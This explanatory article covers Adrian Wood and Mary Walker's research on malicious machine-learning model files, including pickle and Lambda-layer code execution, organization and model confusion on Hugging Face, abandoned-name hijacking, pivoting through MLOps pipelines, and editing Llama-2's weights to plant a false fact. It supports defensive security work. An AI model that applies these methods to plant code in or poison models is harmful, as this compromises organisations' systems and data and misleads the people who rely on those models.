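# Adrian Wood on malicious models and supply-chain attacks against machine learning pipelines

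## Adrian Wood's work and the supply chain he studied

Adrian Wood, a security engineer who goes by threlfall online, showed that machine learning models can carry malicious software into the companies that download them. A machine learning model is a very large set of numbers that a computer has fitted to examples so that it can do tasks such as sorting spam or answering questions. People save models as files and share them. Wood's central claim is that many users are wrong to think of these files as data, much like a spreadsheet. In *You sound … confused anyways*, his slides for a talk in August 2023, he wrote that models are "not 'pure functions'". A pure function only takes an input and returns an output, but a model file can do more because it often holds instructions as well as numbers, and the computer that loads the file will follow them.

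Wood explained this more plainly in an April 2024 interview for ITSPmagazine's *Confused Learning*. Training produces a collection of numbers that do nothing by themselves. Somebody has to package them, move them to another computer and run them there, and the packaging makes the model a program. Wood had been running models since about 2018 but did not realise this until much later. Whoever makes a program can put any code they like in it. A malicious model is a model file that runs an attacker's code when somebody loads or uses it.

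Most sizeable firms have rules about who may install software and where it may come from, but a firm that mistakenly thinks of models as data won't apply those rules to them. It will then run the model file close to its most sensitive records, because its engineers train models on them. When the interviewer asked whether organisations look at a model as an application, Wood's colleague Mary Walker answered, "I think we don't right now."

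Other researchers knew before Wood that a model file can run code. In 2021, the security consultancy Trail of Bits described in *Never a dill moment* what can happen when someone loads an untrusted model, and Wood told ITSPmagazine that conference talks about one of the underlying file formats go back more than fifteen years. Wood's contribution concerns how an attacker can get such a file to an engineer who will run it, and what the attacker finds afterwards.

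### Wood and Walker

Wood started in about 2008 as an independent consultant, mostly on web application security. He soon had more work than he could handle and founded a company, WHITEHACK, which he ran for about eight years before selling parts of it and moving to the United States. There he joined a large bank, first in security research and later on its red team, the security staff who attack their own organisation, with permission, to find its weaknesses. According to InfoconDB's *Adrian Wood / threlfall*, he was lead engineer of the bank's offensive research team and founded its bug bounty programme. A bug bounty programme pays outsiders who find and report flaws in a company's systems under set rules.

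Wood joined Dropbox's red team in about 2022, roughly two years before the April 2024 interview. The undated speaker biography in UNC Charlotte's *Adrian Wood* also places him at Dropbox and lists a talk he gave in April 2024. These sources support the affiliation for 2024, but it may not be current.

Wood's evidence comes from trying his methods on real companies, through red team work and bug bounties. This makes his results more interesting than a demonstration on his own laptop would be, but also harder to check, because companies that pay for bug reports often want the details kept quiet. In the April interview, Dropbox was the only target he named.

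Walker, who goes by mairebear, had worked in security for six or seven years by April 2024, mostly in defence and incident response. She began on a red team but quickly moved to malware analysis and digital forensics (working out what an intruder did from the traces left behind). She wrote forensic tools at Amazon before working in threat intelligence at Dropbox. She knew nothing about machine learning when the project began, and she said so to encourage people like her to come to the talk.

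In the work described in *A cactus coup at the goldrush saloon* (Wood and Walker, 2024), Wood built malicious models, distributed them and explored the systems they gave him access to. Walker developed ways to detect them, built a system for analysing thousands of models, and documented how the files are structured so that investigators could take them apart. Her work grew out of his. She released a detection tool, Dropbox's *Bhakti* (2024), which according to its notes originated in a hunt across Hugging Face in 2023 and 2024 that took shape after Wood began to publish.

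### How a model travels into a company

Wood did his work on Hugging Face, a public repository where people share model files and datasets. Each model's address combines the owner's name with the model's name, and there is usually a description called a model card. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, which announced the chipmaker's agreement to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, Huang (2026) counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies on the site. Malicious models still appear there. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public models in November 2026 and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total.

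Suppose an engineer needs software that extracts names and dates from contracts. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so she searches Hugging Face, skims a few model cards and chooses the model that looks most promising. Engineers Wood interviewed in 2023 described a similar routine, and they had little time and few tools to examine a model before trying it.

Companies differ in what they do next, but the model usually goes through a machine learning pipeline, the connected systems a firm uses to fetch data and models and to train, test, store and run those models. A line of code names the model, and the pipeline downloads it. The engineer tests it on some sample contracts. If it does well, she trains it further on the company's own documents, so the pipeline needs access to the places where they are stored. The pipeline keeps a record of each experiment, including its datasets and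 settings. The finished model goes into the model registry, the company's internal store of models, and other systems load it from there and run it.

The timing and permissions involved in this route matter for everything Wood argued. Testing a model means running it, so a malicious model can act before anyone has decided whether to keep it. A training job also has to save its result, so, as Wood pointed out to ITSPmagazine, the systems that train models can typically write to the registry as well as read from it. An attacker who gets a foothold in those systems, known as initial access, may be able to alter the company's other models too.

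### The comparison with software packages

Programmers have long relied on similar public collections of ready-made code packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A developer names a package, a tool fetches it, and the code runs on the developer's machine and later on the company's servers. Attackers have long known that they can publish a package under a name one letter away from a popular one, or steal a maintainer's account and release a malicious update. Dark Reading's *ML Model Repositories* (2024), a trade press preview of Wood and Walker's talk in Singapore, mainly argued that sites like Hugging Face give attackers the same opportunities.

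In *Machine learning models have a supply chain problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues diagram the close parallel between the supply chains for ordinary software and open models. The software diagram runs from the producer through source code and a build step to a package and its consumer. It marks the points where an attacker can make an unauthorised change to the source, compromise a dependency, tamper with the build or swap the package. In the diagram for open models, training replaces the build and the model replaces the package. The machine learning supply chain, in this sense, is everything an organisation takes from outside to build its own models: other people's models, datasets, code and services.

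The differences between the supply chains for models and packages mostly put defenders at a disadvantage. Wood told ITSPmagazine that most companies have learned to restrict direct access to npm and PyPI. Their developers get packages from an internal store, run on products such as Artifactory or Nexus, where the security team has some control over which packages are allowed. In 2023 Wood found that those products did not protect companies against bad models the way they did against bad packages.

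Models are also harder to inspect than software packages. A reviewer can, at least in principle, read a package's source code, but a model is mostly numbers, sometimes many gigabytes of them. Checking whether it gives good answers is natural but of little use here, because, as Wood and Walker warned, a model can contain malware and still give accurate results. In a 2024 episode of the podcast Bare Knuckles and Brass Tacks, Wood said the attack resembles a software supply chain attack but takes place in a far more complex environment, and that a defender has to understand the company's own pipeline first.

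The comparison with npm and PyPI should reassure people a little in one respect, because both had the same problems earlier and their operators worked out partial remedies that a model repository can copy. Wood has pressed this point harder than most. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), a post on his blog, he worried more about the site features that bring bad files to a victim than about the presence of those files in a huge collection.

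### The public record, 2023 to 2024

Wood's first post on the subject is dated 30 March 2023. In it, he argued that models are programs by design, so the risk is not a bug someone can fix. He had no list of companies that had suffered such an attack and offered the post as preparation for what he expected to come.

By August he had tried it, and he described the operation in a talk at the AI Village of DEF CON 31. DEF CON is a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, and its "villages" are smaller programmes on one theme. The talk covered why machine learning systems make good targets, how to place a model on Hugging Face, and what to look for once inside. It also introduced organization confusion, the trick that gave the talk its title, in which an attacker registers a company's name on a model repository and the company's own employees ask to join. Wood discovered the trick by accident,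 after registering company names only to make his uploads look credible.

The Offensive ML Playbook, an online collection of attack techniques, followed on 26 October 2023. On 17 February 2024 Wood and Walker presented an hour-long session at CactusCon, a conference in Arizona. The session's abstract contains Wood's boldest claim about his results, that he had compromised "some of the largest companies in the world". The claim is plausible given how he worked, but he is the only public source for it. It is his own account of his successes and includes no count of attempts or failures, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

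*Practicalities of Malicious Models* came out on 4 March, and on 18 April 2024 the pair gave their best-known talk, "Confused Learning: Supply Chain Attacks through Machine Learning Models", at Black Hat Asia in Singapore. Black Hat is a professional conference with a selective programme, and other researchers cite this version of the work. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, IBM's X-Force Red team credited Wood and Walker with the work on altering models in open repositories to make the models run code. The team distinguished this from its own subject, which was stealing data and models through MLOps platforms (the software companies use to manage their pipelines) and poisoning the training data held there.

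Wood appeared on podcasts during much of the rest of 2024, including The MLSecOps Podcast's *Practical Offensive and Adversarial ML for Red Teams*. Its host, Protect AI, sells security products for machine learning and so had a commercial interest in the topic. Wood and Walker have also been credited with a DEF CON 32 talk on supply chains and MLOps platforms, but the talk remains unconfirmed because neither the AI Village (2024) programme nor the longer list in tl;dr sec's *Every AI Talk from DEF CON 2024* includes either of them.

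### The Offensive ML Playbook

Wood wrote the Offensive ML Playbook (2023) for red teams. A red team operator who has reached a company's machine learning systems wants to know which techniques will work there, and finding out from the academic literature is slow. Wood therefore favoured attacks with code that a reader can run right away, and he tested most of them himself. He described the approach as "PoC or GTFO type logic", after a hacker slogan that means show a working proof of concept or leave. He admitted that the collection is uneven, with some polished pages and others that hold a few bullet points he jotted down at conferences.

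Version 2.0.0, dated 26 October 2024, has four categories. Offensive machine learning means using models to attack other things. Adversarial machine learning means attacking models themselves, for example with inputs that fool an image classifier. The third category, supply chain attacks, covers the material Wood is known for, and he noted that an outsider can usually carry out these attacks without breaking in first. The fourth category, defensive machine learning, is the newest.

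Nearly all the adversarial and supply chain entries carry an identifier from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. The American non-profit MITRE compiles it from observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams. The identifiers give red teams and defenders a common vocabulary. If a red team reports using a certain ATLAS technique, the defenders can look it up, see which of their controls should have caught it and compare notes with other companies. The identifiers are also stored in each page's properties, so software can do some of the matching.

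One argument against publishing such code is that it gives criminals a tested tool they would otherwise have to write themselves. Wood told ITSPmagazine that the attacks don't require much sophistication, only the ability to operate a command and control system (the software intruders use to control machines they have broken into), which he said most hackers have. If he is right, the objection is stronger, because ready-made code makes attacks that already require little skill even easier.

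Wood would presumably answer that the barrier was already low and that only defenders had failed to notice. Trail of Bits had released a tool in 2021 that could create malicious files as well as examine them. A company that believes an attack has no practical importance outside the laboratory has no reason to spend money on it, but a red team can change its managers' minds by carrying out the attack in front of them. There is some evidence that openness helped. Walker's hunt and her detection tool followed from Wood's posts, and the Offensive ML Playbook now lists that tool among its defensive entries. This is a good argument for explaining how the attack works but a weaker one for releasing the finished code, although a detection rule is hard to test without a sample.

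By March 2024, after publishing his work, Wood was amused to find his own payloads in other people's articles about malicious models on Hugging Face. He thought many of the supposedly malicious models then on the site had been uploaded by bounty hunters and red teamers. He gave no count, but if his impression was right, early tallies of malicious models partly reflected how many researchers had taken up the subject, which makes them harder to use as evidence of real attacks.

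## How a model file can carry a program

Wood's phrase "not pure functions" applies to the model file, which has to hold enough for another computer to rebuild the model. In many formats, that can include code. The arithmetic inside a model is usually a pure function, meaning the same input and weights give the same answer.

### What a saved model contains

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic with its own weights. *Save, serialize, and export models*, Kovelamudi and Chollet's guide to the neural network library Keras, gives an example with a layer that turns 784 input values into 64. The layer needs 50,240 weights, which is 784 × 64 plus one for each of the 64 results. A computer can't run the network from these numbers alone, because they don't specify what arithmetic to do with them or which layer comes next.

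Keras saves a model's architecture along with its weights. A current Keras file is a zip archive containing the architecture as a list of layers and their settings, the weights, and some details such as the Keras version. When an engineer loads the file, Keras reads the list, builds and connects the layers, and copies in the weights, giving her a working model without her having written any of it.

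Loading a model means following instructions from whoever made the file. This is usually fine because the instructions only pick from layers that Keras already has, and an instruction like "build a layer with 64 outputs" can't do much damage. The risk comes from formats that let the file include its own code.

### The Lambda layer

Developers often want a small operation that Keras doesn't supply, and they can add one in two ways. The first is to write a new type of layer in Python. Keras then saves only the layer's name and settings, so anyone who loads the model must already have the code. The second is to use a Lambda layer, which wraps any Python function. Keras saves that function inside the model file, in compiled form. This suited Wood, who pointed out in a March 2023 post on his blog, 5stars217, that the attack is self-contained, with no extra code for the victim to load.

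In a harmless example, a model has three layers. The first multiplies its input by 1.5, the second is a Lambda layer that prints "hello" on the screen and passes its input on unchanged, and the third adds 4. If the input is 2, the first layer outputs 3, the Lambda layer prints "hello" and passes on the 3, and the third layer outputs 7. The model would give the same output for every input without the Lambda layer, so a company that tested both versions on 10,000 examples would get the same accuracy score. Counting the weights wouldn't reveal the layer either, because this Lambda layer has none.

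A pure function can't print "hello", because printing is a side effect, which is what programmers call anything a function does beyond returning its answer. A Keras Lambda layer can do more than print, so an attacker could use one to read files or contact another computer, with whatever permissions the program running the model has. Wood's slogan is therefore right about these files but a little too broad about models, because the arithmetic in the example stayed pure and only the added instruction had a side effect. This distinction is useful to defenders, because a file format could store the arithmetic without allowing the instruction.

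Wood also thought it unusual for a published model to contain a Lambda layer, since developers mostly use them for quick experiments. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library that includes Keras, recommends them for much the same purpose. A Lambda layer in a downloaded model is a good reason to investigate, though an honest developer may have left it in.

### Pickle

The other main route is Python's pickle format. Pickle serializes a program's objects, which means it turns them into a file that can be loaded again later. PyTorch, TensorFlow's main rival, uses it by default to save models.

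Pickle can save a very wide range of Python objects, including types that programmers define. To do this, a pickle file contains a series of steps for rebuilding the object, and a step can make Python find a named function and call it. In a harmless file, the function might create an empty table for later steps to fill, but an attacker can name a different function.

A pickle file normally holds a function's name and not its code, whereas a Lambda layer carries the code itself. A name is often enough for an attack, because every computer that runs Python already has functions for deleting files and starting other programs. Python's developers tell readers of the official *pickle* documentation to "Only unpickle data you trust". For untrusted data, they suggest formats such as JSON, a simple text format that doesn't create this risk when a program loads it.

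### When the code runs

Code in a pickle file can run while the file is loading. An engineer who loads one just to inspect it may run an attacker's program, even if she never uses the model.

Other formats can delay malicious code until after the model loads. SavedModel, an older TensorFlow format, stores the model as a graph of operations that TensorFlow carries out when data arrives. The security company Palo Alto Networks therefore treats it as a threat when the model runs, not when it loads. JFrog's *Keras model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code*, however, classes the function in a Lambda layer as a threat on loading, probably because Keras passes placeholder values through the layers while it rebuilds some models. The layer also stays in the model, so the function can run again whenever the model is trained or makes a prediction.

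Which machine the attacker reaches depends on when the code runs. Code that runs on loading first reaches whatever computer the engineer uses to try out models. Code that runs later can travel with the model into a training job or a service for customers. Wood put the highest risk in training and inference (using a trained model to produce answers). That makes sense in terms of potential damage, because those systems handle the company's data. But code that runs on loading acts before the company has tested anything.

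### Whether this is a flaw

In their security policy, TensorFlow's developers describe models as programs and treat running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code. They advise running such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. They don't count harm done by an untrusted model outside a sandbox as a vulnerability.

Google took the same position when the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that publicises software flaws, looked into Lambda layers. *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), the centre's warning, reports that Google thought its documentation covered the matter sufficiently. The centre published the warning anyway, with an official vulnerability number, to get people to update.

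Google's position is reasonable, because a library that runs whatever computation a developer designs can't promise that every computation is benign, and Lambda layers work as intended. Wood accepted this in his 2023 post, but he was concerned that some people are surprised to learn that models carry the same risks as other software. The CERT Coordination Center similarly worried that people who load a model with a library they trust may assume that only the library's own code will run and that the model will only make a prediction.

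Neither Wood nor the centre surveyed users, so their evidence doesn't show how many misunderstand the risk. Many plausibly do, partly because of how the projects documented the feature. The Keras 2 page, Keras' *Lambda layer*, warned that the saved form was "fundamentally non-portable", meaning it might not work on another computer, but developers had to go to a separate policy to learn about the security risk. The equivalent TensorFlow page adds "and potentially unsafe". Keras and PyTorch have also since changed their software's defaults, which they would have had little reason to do if written warnings were enough.

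### Safer defaults in Keras and PyTorch

Keras acted first. Its version 2.13, released in 2023, turned on a "safe mode" that stops with an error when a file contains a Lambda layer, unless the user switches it off. However, according to TensorFlow's reference page for the loading function, the setting covers only the newer Keras format, not the older SavedModel and H5 formats. This left a large gap, which included the example in Wood's 2023 post, an H5 model from Google's Flan-T5 family.

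Keras' developers have since narrowed the gap. In January 2026, Keras 3.13.2 extended safe mode to a type of layer that loads external TensorFlow models. In June, Keras 3.12.2, an update to an earlier series, applied stricter checks to H5 files.

PyTorch made a bigger change. Its standard loading function used to run the full pickle process unless the user chose a safer mode. In November 2024, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that version 2.6 would make the safer mode the default. That mode imports nothing while loading and calls only a short list of approved functions, mostly those needed to rebuild tensors, the grids of numbers that hold a model's weights. The announcement cited a case at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which an intern attacked large training jobs by putting malicious code into saved models. PyTorch's release notes called the new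 default an important security improvement, and the developers adopted it even though it would break some existing programs.

This is also the change's main weakness. Some harmless files now fail to load. According to the error message, reproduced in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, loading the file with the restriction off "will likely succeed" but could let it run any code, so the user should do this only if the file comes from a trusted source. An engineer with a deadline and a promising model will be tempted to turn the restriction off anyway. A company can reduce the temptation with a setting that forces restricted loading everywhere, including in programs written to use the old behaviour.

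PyTorch's developers give mixed advice about how far to trust the new default. PyTorch's *Security Policy* calls it secure "to our knowledge", but *torch.load* tells users never to load data from an untrusted source. The stricter advice looks right, because both projects' restrictions have had flaws that could have let a malicious file run code, as described in vulnerability notices such as *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, and Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*.

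### What each format can hold

A file format that cannot store code gives stronger protection than a default setting, because the loader has no embedded code to run.

Pickle is the most permissive format, since it can rebuild almost any Python object and call functions along the way. The older Keras formats can store a narrower range of objects but can still include Lambda layers. Removing those layers doesn't make a TensorFlow model safe, because TensorFlow's built-in operations can do so much that its developers tell users to assume a SavedModel file can run any code. *My model is malware to you*, a conference paper from May 2025, examined how attackers can misuse these operations.

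ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, still stores the architecture but describes it with a more limited set of operations. Wood mentioned it in 2023 as one of the formats that are "supposed to be" safer. It does have that reputation, but he didn't report testing it.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face created as a safe alternative, stores only tensors and the labels that identify them. PyTorch's developers rate it as the safest option and also the most restricted. In the three-layer example, a safetensors file could hold the 1.5 and the 4 but not the instruction to print "hello". It couldn't hold the instructions to multiply and add either, so the person loading it has to get the architecture from somewhere else. Wood suggested a similar split in 2023, in which a company would load experimental weights into an architecture it already trusts.

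To make switching easier, Hugging Face released a tool that automatically converts PyTorch models to safetensors, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). *PickleBall* (2025) tracked the formats of Hugging Face models with at least 1,000 downloads a month, up to March 2025. Pickle files were still common and their monthly downloads were rising, while models available only in safer formats had far fewer downloads.

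The share of engineers who now use a safe format is harder to estimate. The researchers counted a model in the pickle group if its page had at least one pickle file, even if the page also offered a safetensors copy, so some of those downloads may have been of the safe version. The figures also predate most of the period since PyTorch changed its default. They are good evidence that companies will keep coming across pickle files for some time, but weaker evidence of how many people load them unsafely.

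### What a safe format leaves open

A safe format stops code embedded in the model file, but it doesn't stop poisoned weights or unsafe code that comes beside the file.

Safetensors stores whatever numbers it receives. If an attacker has poisoned a fraud detection model by altering its weights so that it approves certain payments, the file will load without running any foreign code, and the model will still approve those payments. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* treats embedded code separately from poisoning and from back doors, which make a model misbehave on a particular input. Companies need to do the same, because a file with no code in it can still hold a model that gives harmful answers.

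The other gap is that safetensors leaves out the model's architecture. For a common design, the architecture comes from a library the company already uses. For a new one, the publisher may supply Python files alongside the weights, which the engineer's software has to run before the model will work. PyTorch's developers recommend distributing code and weights separately and checking who wrote the code. Their own tool for fetching shared models, torch.hub, used to run code from untrusted sources by default after giving only a warning. Since PyTorch's *pypi torch 2.11.0* release in March 2026, it has asked the user to confirm first. But an engineer who picked a model because its weights were in safetensors may well say yes and run a stranger's code.

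## How a malicious model enters a company and what it can reach

A malicious model does nothing until somebody loads it, and an engineer browsing Hugging Face has millions of other models to choose from. In 2023 Wood tried several ways, at roughly the same time, to get a wide range of companies to load his models. The one that worked best didn't require anyone to choose a stranger's model.

### Organization confusion

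An organization on Hugging Face is a shared account where several people can work on the same models. When Wood tried creating organizations, any user could register one under any unclaimed name, whatever their email address, and some famous companies hadn't claimed theirs. Wood told ITSPmagazine that he took several of these names, including Dropbox's. Employees found the accounts on their own and asked to join, and he let them in and gave them permission to upload.

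The administrator of such an account can read and change everything in it, including models that members have marked private. If an employee uploads a model her team already uses, the attacker can add code to it. When the team's pipeline downloads the model again from what everyone believes is the company's own account, the code runs inside the company. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, Wood called this the "single most effective way" he had found to get malicious models in front of people. Instead of waiting for employees to ask to join, the attacker can invite them by email, and the invitation looks official because it comes from Hugging Face. Even if the added code never runs, the attacker has a copy of any private model that an employee uploads.

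Hugging Face offered a "verified" badge to organizations that could prove they controlled a matching web domain. Wood didn't notice the badge for most of the operation, and not having one didn't seem to put employees off. A missing badge gave them little reason for suspicion, because few organizations had one. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) counted 199 verified organizations out of 6,243, or about 3%.

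Other people were taking company names too. While scanning more than 500,000 models in 2024, the security company Protect AI found accounts using the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson and others. Several hosted models containing malicious code, according to Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. The company added that people can easily overlook a missing badge on the website and that a program fetching a model couldn't check for one at all. This is good independent evidence that the names were available and misused. But Protect AI didn't report any employees joining the fake accounts, which is what made Wood's method unusual.

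Wood is the main source for that part. He published a screenshot of people asking to join, which makes the requests the best-supported step he describes. The later steps are less clear, because someone who joins may never upload anything, and the company may never download from the account again. Wood wrote that members "sometimes" created repositories, but he gave no figures for any step. Sources also disagree about whether he tampered with employees' uploads. Dark Reading described this as something he could have done, while the MITRE ATLAS entry on the case, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, lists it as something he did.

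### Lookalike names and hype

Typosquatting means registering a name that people will mistake for a better-known one, usually because it differs by a letter or two. Wood considered it an ordinary trick but thought Hugging Face's typeface made it a little easier, because characters such as 1 and l were hard to tell apart. New publishers also appear so often in machine learning that an unfamiliar name isn't much of a warning.

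In 2025, university researchers in Beijing and Wuhan compared the names of 1,020,755 Hugging Face models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 possible squats. About 10% of these, or roughly 160 models, had suspicious or harmful characteristics, which is about one in 6,000 of all the models compared. Among 127,011 organizations, 302 had names that fitted a squatting pattern, and the researchers saw explicit malicious intent in about 5% of those, or around 15 accounts.

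These numbers are small, but they don't measure how often engineers load the wrong model. One convincing copy of a popular model could matter more than a hundred that nobody finds. The method also looked for names resembling popular ones, so it probably missed some of what Wood did, such as registering a company's correctly spelled name before the company did.

An attacker can also use hype to attract engineers. Walker told Dark Reading that a model from "some random person" can suddenly become popular on Hugging Face, so people don't always stick to publishers they know. Wood noted in *You sound … confused* that download and like counts were easy to inflate.

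An unknown attacker combined these tricks in the spring of 2026. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter, and a repository under the name Open-OSS copied its model card almost word for word. The copy reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, judged in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the attacker had almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The model card included instructions to run a script, which on Windows installed software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

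This case supports what Wood said about names and popularity better than it supports his argument about model files. The harmful code was in a script beside the model, and the user had to run it, so an engineer who loaded only the weights would have been safe. The number of victims is unknown because the download count was probably mostly fake.

### Model confusion and abandoned names

Software can pick the wrong model even when everyone has read the name correctly. Wood called this risk model confusion and compared it to Alex Birsan's work on dependency confusion. In the machine-generated ITSPmagazine transcript, he dates that work to about 2018, but Birsan published it in February 2021.

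Birsan's idea was to publish packages on a public site under the same names that companies used internally for their private packages. Willison (2021), in *10th February 2021*, pointed out that one common setting made Python's installer check both the public and private sources and take whichever package had the higher version number. The attacker only had to choose a high number. Schneier (2021), in *Dependency Confusion*, reported that Birsan got harmless code into applications at 35 major firms, including Apple and Microsoft, and earned $130,000 in bug bounties.

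For models, the confusion is between a folder and a username. A common loading function accepts either a local path or a Hugging Face address, and the two can look identical. Suppose a developer keeps a model in a folder called "checkpoints", then shares the code without the model. When a colleague runs the code, the function can't find the folder, so it downloads whatever model the Hugging Face user "checkpoints" has published under the same name.

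The security company Checkmarx found that this username was free and claimed it to keep attackers out. Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion* showed that official sample code from a Fortune 500 company would run a program chosen by the researchers. The company fixed the sample within a day. Such an attack can run code only if the developer has allowed the publisher's own code to run. Otherwise, it can only supply a bad model. Checkmarx found no malicious use, although other people had already taken several similar usernames for reasons it couldn't determine.

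Model confusion seems to work in fewer situations than Birsan's attack. A package manager could install his fake package even when the real one was available, but in Checkmarx's test the local model loaded whenever it was present. Model confusion therefore works only when the local file is missing, which often happens when people share code. Wood tried model confusion along with other methods but gave no separate results for it.

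Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and recreate its models' addresses. Any pipeline that still downloads a model from one of those addresses will get the new owner's version.

When a publisher deletes its account, a company that uses its model may notice because the company's software stops working for a while. The company is much less likely to notice if the publisher first moved the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the software keeps working after the old account is deleted. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect stops and the software downloads the stranger's model instead.

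Unit 42 tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Its researchers registered abandoned names that the services still listed, uploaded models containing code that would connect back to the researchers, and deployed those models. Both services ran the code. The researchers also found thousands of public code projects that referred to models whose names a stranger could claim. Google has scanned daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025.

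This is stronger evidence than Wood's for one step of the attack, because the researchers named the platforms and described what they reached. But they deployed the models themselves, so the tests don't show that any customer would have chosen them. On Vertex AI they reached only a dedicated container, an isolated software environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

### Why the pipeline is a good place to land

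Wood preferred to target machine learning pipelines because the company's data is already within reach there, and a training job that reads a lot of it looks normal. An attacker who gets in through a malicious email attachment, by contrast, usually starts on an office laptop and has to search for something valuable.

Engineers there also routinely run unfamiliar code when they try new models and libraries, often on temporary machines that have fewer security controls than permanent ones. Wood found accessible passwords and access keys for other databases, some of them in engineers' notebooks (documents that mix code with its results). Walker called such environments "scrappy" because their builders want to move fast.

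IBM's X-Force team reached a similar view from its own work on MLOps platforms, finding that the rush to adopt AI had often left weak controls and direct access to sensitive data stores. Automation may have increased the risk since then. In *The Model Is the Malware*, presented at DEF CON 34 in 2026, Ali and Case warned that AI agents and automated pipelines may select, test and deploy outside models before anyone has reviewed them.

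How far an intruder can go from there depends on how the company has set up its platform. The software company JFrog examined this for six popular open-source MLOps platforms and disclosed more than 20 vulnerabilities. JFrog's Shachar Menashe presented the research in a conference talk, according to tl;dr sec (2024). The research is separate from Wood and Walker's work but starts from the same premise that models are code.

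JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024) describes how an attack could spread from one malicious model. A data scientist loads the model, and the attacker finds her saved login for the model registry. He uses it to add code to the models stored there. Colleagues and servers that fetch the latest versions then run the code. Wood observes that training jobs can typically write to the registry, which would make this easier still. In some companies the attacker wouldn't need a login, because the machine learning platforms Seldon Core, MLRun and Metaflow by default let anyone who could reach them over the network run code.

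JFrog also tested two platforms that run finished models for users. In KServe, a malicious model ran its code but couldn't reach other models or datasets without a further vulnerability. Seldon Core kept all its models in the same container, so one malicious model could steal or alter the others. Wood's description of pipelines as a short route to a company's most valuable data is therefore right about some designs and too pessimistic about others. JFrog sells security products for this software, but it named the platform that contained the malicious model as well as those that didn't, which makes its findings easier to trust. JFrog projected the company-wide infection from the parts it tested and didn't observe it happening.

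### The dismissed alert

One of Wood's early malicious models set off an alert at a company he hasn't named. The investigator wrote that the behaviour "may be expected due to machine learning training" and asked the team to confirm that the user was meant to be training a model. According to Wood, nobody took it further. He thought checking the program his model had installed against a public malware database would have exposed it.

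The security software worked, since it detected the program and alerted someone. The investigator's suggestion was understandable too. A strange new program that starts by itself is alarming on an accountant's laptop, but on a machine used for training, new programs start all day and nearly all of them are harmless. An investigator who treated each one as an attack would have little time for anything else.

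This was one alert at one company, and Wood's account is the only one available. It doesn't show how often investigators make this mistake, and Wood presumably wouldn't know about alerts his other models raised unless someone told him. But it is a concrete example of his worry about normal-looking activity, because the investigator gave the explanation an attacker would hope for.

### Changing what a model believes about Australia

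Wood also wanted to know how hard it would be to poison a language model once he was inside. He chose Llama-2-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights that Meta lets people download, and used EasyEdit, a free tool for correcting facts in language models. The user enters a question, the model's expected current answer and a new answer, and EasyEdit adjusts the weights so that the model gives the new one. Wood asked for the capital of Australia and changed the answer from Canberra to Sydney.

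He told ITSPmagazine that he was surprised by how easy this was, since he didn't consider himself an expert. The configuration file was "basically written in English". His experiment is good evidence that someone with write access to a model can change one of its answers without knowing much about machine learning.

It is much weaker evidence that the change would go unnoticed. Wood called such edits extremely difficult to detect, but he didn't report comparing the model's general performance before and after, asking related questions (such as where Australia's parliament meets), or checking whether the edit survived further training. A separate experiment, PoisonGPT, comes closer to testing whether an edit would go unnoticed. Its researchers published a poisoned model under a name resembling the original's, and the MITRE ATLAS entry, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, describes the altered model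 as equally effective and its behaviour as hard to detect.

Walker pointed out that companies use editing tools for legitimate corrections. Even with a perfect log, an investigator could tell only that somebody had changed the model, and would still have to work out whether the company had wanted the change.

Wood suggested that similar edits could be horrifying in medicine, defence or infrastructure. That is possible, but making a model give the wrong capital city doesn't show it. An attacker would have to know which answers affect real decisions, change them without causing obvious errors elsewhere, and get the edited model through any tests the company runs before using it. It is also unclear whether Wood altered a model that a company was using. In the interview he said he made the edit through his access to a pipeline, while the MITRE ATLAS entry on his case describes it as a demonstration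 of what the tool could do. He told bug bounty hunters to stop before this stage.

### Researchers and criminals

Wood's impression in 2024 was that bounty hunters and red teamers had uploaded many of the supposedly malicious models on Hugging Face. This is hard to check from the files alone, because a bounty hunter and a thief could both write code that copies a machine's settings. A bounty hunter has to prove that code ran on a company's machine and can do so with the copied settings, while a thief would want them because they often include access keys. Protect AI found one model, under the name of the retailer Alshaya, that sent these settings to an outside server, and either kind of uploader could have written it.

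Some finds look more hostile. Dark Reading reported that early in 2024 JFrog had discovered a model that gave its maker full control of any machine that loaded it. ReversingLabs, another security company, later found models that opened a similar remote connection. MITRE ATLAS logged that discovery as a real incident rather than an exercise, but PromptRiskDB's *Malicious Models on Hugging Face*, which reproduces the entry, lists the attacker as unknown. Wood's own models also gave him remote control, so that ability alone doesn't show what a model's maker intended.

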